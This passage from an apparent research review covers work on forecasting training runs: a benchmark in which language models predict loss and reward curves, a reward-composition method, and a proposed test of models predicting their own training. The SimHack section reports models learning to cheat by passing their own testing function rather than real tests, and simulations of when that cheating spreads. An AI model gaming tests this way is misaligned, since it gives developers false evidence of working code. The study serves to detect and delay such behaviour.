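and adding this up over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, 10 gave it one chance in ten, and 80 gave it nine in ten.

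This explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts can consist of 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. If the lock has changed in 5% of problems, the hammer can work in 1,280 of the small groups but only 20 of the large ones. If p were, for illustration, 2% in those groups, we would expect at least one success in about 99 of the small groups and about 20 of the large ones. In the experiments, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4, compared with one of ten with groups of 256.

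The count suggests that self-knowledge could be more useful for reinforcement learning than for SFT, because the result depends heavily on what the model already does, including actions so rare that an outsider would need many samples to measure them. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimate even their common tendencies poorly. The count also gives only the odds. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules tested and 53 learned to switch on all nine, and runs with the same settings could end up in either group. The threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changes with the learning rate and optimizer, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to a large model.

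### Forecasting the rest of a training curve

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast real training runs from the runs' settings and early results. Its benchmark has 682 runs, with 150 each of pretraining (a model's original training), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individuals and institutions had posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

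Each record contains a configuration, a text and a curve. The configuration lists numbers such as the learning rate, batch size and model size. The text describes the task and data and includes excerpts of the training code. The curve shows how the loss or reward changed during the run. The forecaster receives the first 20% of the curve, usually as ten averages, and predicts its value at eight later points, with a range for each.

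Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models. Six are proprietary: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other five have open weights: Kimi K3, Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.5-9B. The skill score compares each forecast with simply repeating the last observed value:

S = 1 − R, where R is the geometric mean of (forecast error / error of repeating the last value).

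If a forecast has a quarter of that error on one run and all of it on another, R is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, and S is also 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means that repeating the last value would have been more accurate. Zhao and colleagues average within each source of runs first, so that a source with many runs doesn't dominate the score.

| Forecaster | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
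|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| LC-PFN (curve fitting) | 0.55 | 0.13 |

LC-PFN, a network trained on artificial learning curves, receives only the start of the curve. The best language models beat it on fine-tuning, with scores of 0.63 to 0.65. On reinforcement learning, the proprietary models score from −0.15 to 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores lowest because it forecast that rewards would keep rising. Its central forecast was outside the range of values the reward ever took in 49% of cases, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

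The fine-tuning result comes from a narrow sample, since 100 of the 150 runs belong to one sweep, a set of runs that differ in just a few settings. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.31 on the Hugging Face runs, which log their progress less often.

As in the studies of side effects, records of earlier runs helped. When Zhao and colleagues added the full curves of three related runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on pretraining and fine-tuning fell by 39%. But when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on past runs, using more runs made its forecasts of reinforcement learning worse. It scored −0.08 on reward curves after training on 918 runs and −0.64 after training on 8,727. Nearly all the added runs were pretraining runs, so they may have taught the model to expect the wrong kind of curve. A later model, whose training data included 1,349 reinforcement-learning runs, scored 0.22 on the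 reward curves in a separate test set.

### With only the settings

A developer deciding whether to start a run doesn't have the first 20% of its curve, so Zhao and colleagues also tested models given only the configurations of 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 1.32 times that of a baseline that repeats the value at the 20% mark, a skill of −0.32. Claude Opus 5 scored −0.57 and Muse-Glimmer-30B −3.41. With the first 20% of the curve, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about 0.6. The baseline is hard to match without the curve because it uses a value from a fifth of the way through the run. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also only modestly beat the average curve of past runs from the same group, which scored −0.53. This test included no reinforcement learning.

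The models were better at ranking runs than at predicting exact losses. In another test, where GPT-5.6 Sol saw none of the curve, its predicted final losses had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.82 with the actual ones, depending on the source. Such rankings could help a developer choose between settings even if the predicted losses were inaccurate.

Zhao and colleagues also showed models two finished curves from the same sweep and asked which settings had produced which. The five best models were right 82–86% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 reached 91% on reinforcement learning. But when the researchers had Claude Opus 5 forecast both curves from their first 20% and matched each forecast to the closer curve, its accuracy was 47%, no better than chance. Recognizing a setting's effect in a finished curve is evidently easier than predicting it.

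Including the start of the curve may even have made the models rely less on the settings. On 256 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts identified the right match 64% of the time without the start of the curve and 50% with it. When it had the start of a pretraining or fine-tuning run, giving it the other run's settings barely changed its forecast.

### What a description adds

With the curve and configuration held fixed, adding the description or code did not consistently improve forecasts on 200 runs. Average errors ranged from 6% lower to 7% higher. The models may have used the text mainly to recognize the kind of run, since GPT-5.6 Sol's error hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues replaced a run's settings, description and code with those of another run from the same source. On reinforcement learning, adding all three to the curve raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43 but gave GPT-5.6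 Sol no clear gain.

A description was much more useful when it specified a change to the run. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters 72 times. In half of the runs, they froze the embeddings (the weights that represent each token) partway through training, after the observed curves ended at the 20% mark. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both identified the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run with the lower loss at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the actual increase of 0.116.

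However, all 36 pairs repeat one question. People would normally expect freezing part of a model early to hurt, so a forecaster that applied this rule would get every pair right. Claude Opus 5 was right for 73% of 33 pairs on a subtler change, the length of the final period in which the learning rate falls. These results show that models can apply some general knowledge of training to a run they haven't seen, but not that they can work out an unfamiliar side effect.

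### From rewards to behavior

Even a perfect forecast of a reward curve could miss the behavior a developer cares about. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. A solution earned full reward if it passed either the real tests or the model's own version of the testing function. Reward could therefore rise in the same way whether a model was learning to program or learning to cheat.

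Their forecasting method predicts when cheating will take over, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheat. It represents the model by three probabilities for each problem: a correct solution, a cheat, or anything else. At every simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities and updates them. In simplified form,

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β,

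where α strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a problem, and β lets success on one problem change its behavior on others. Both depend on the attempts just drawn. Deng and colleagues estimated these effects from ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, then simulated eight training plans for the larger Qwen3-4B. Before each simulation, they sampled the larger model's answers to find its starting probabilities.

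The simulator's forecasts of the step at which cheating took over were typically off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation across the eight plans was 0.85. Running each plan five times and using the median to predict five more runs gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The simulator was more accurate because five runs are a noisy sample, while it pooled what it had learned from the smaller model and repeated each simulation 100 times.

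How often the model cheated before training would not have been enough to predict when cheating would spread. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark, and changing the order of the problems or the learning rate could greatly change the timing. Starting with easy problems led to cheating sooner than many other orders did. The researchers used the simulator to find four orders that delayed cheating by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones, and they confirmed the delay in real runs. The method has so far worked only on problems from the same collection, with a loophole the researchers knew about and could detect. It predicts when a known form of cheating will spread, but it does not predict which new form the model might discover.

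PoEM predicts the trained model's responses directly. It starts from models that have already been trained on other rewards. In the formula from earlier, a reward changes the log-probability of a response by r / β, apart from a constant for each prompt. If a new reward is half formality and half readability, the changes therefore combine in the same proportions:

log p_new = log p + ½(log p_formality − log p) + ½(log p_readability − log p) + constant.

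Given an unfamiliar reward, Hamidieh and colleagues score a small sample of responses with it and use regression to find the weights. When the new reward was a mixture of old ones, their method recovered most of the gain from training, and its errors were often similar to the difference between two training runs. For other rewards, they first check how well the existing models can account for the scores. If the fit is poor, the developer should not rely on the forecast. With this method, a developer can read sample answers before training, including answers to questions the reward did not cover, but only if a suitable set of trained models already exists.

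### Asking the model being trained

None of these studies tests self-forecasting. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, outside models forecast losses and rewards. The other methods use the target model's probabilities, but a researcher or a simulator does the forecasting. A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a model is told a reward, predicts its own later behavior and is then trained on that reward. The search did not cover blogs or forums, where small experiments often appear first.

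To turn the training-curve benchmark into such a test, researchers would have to measure the model's behavior before and after each run instead of the run's loss or reward. They would also have to collect forecasts from the model about to be trained, before the first training step. The pretraining runs could not be used, because no model exists yet to ask. Many of the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs start from small models, which may forecast poorly for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

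Deng and colleagues' programming problems would be a good place to start. Researchers could show Qwen3-4B some of the problems, the scoring rule and the planned number of steps, and ask how often it would cheat by the end of training. They would need to describe the scoring rule without pointing out the loophole, because that would give away much of the answer. The test would also need cross-prediction with another model of similar ability, and several runs of each plan, because the timing varies between runs with the same settings.

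*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a technique that could sharpen the test. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tunes one copy of a model to make a chosen behavior more likely and another to make it almost disappear. Researchers could ask both copies the same question about the same reward. An outsider who isn't told which copy is which would have to give one forecast for both. If the copies' own forecasts differed in the right direction, they would be using information about themselves that the prompt doesn't contain. Comparing their forecasts with those of a second outsider, who can sample the copies' answers, would show whether asking a model has any advantage over testing it.
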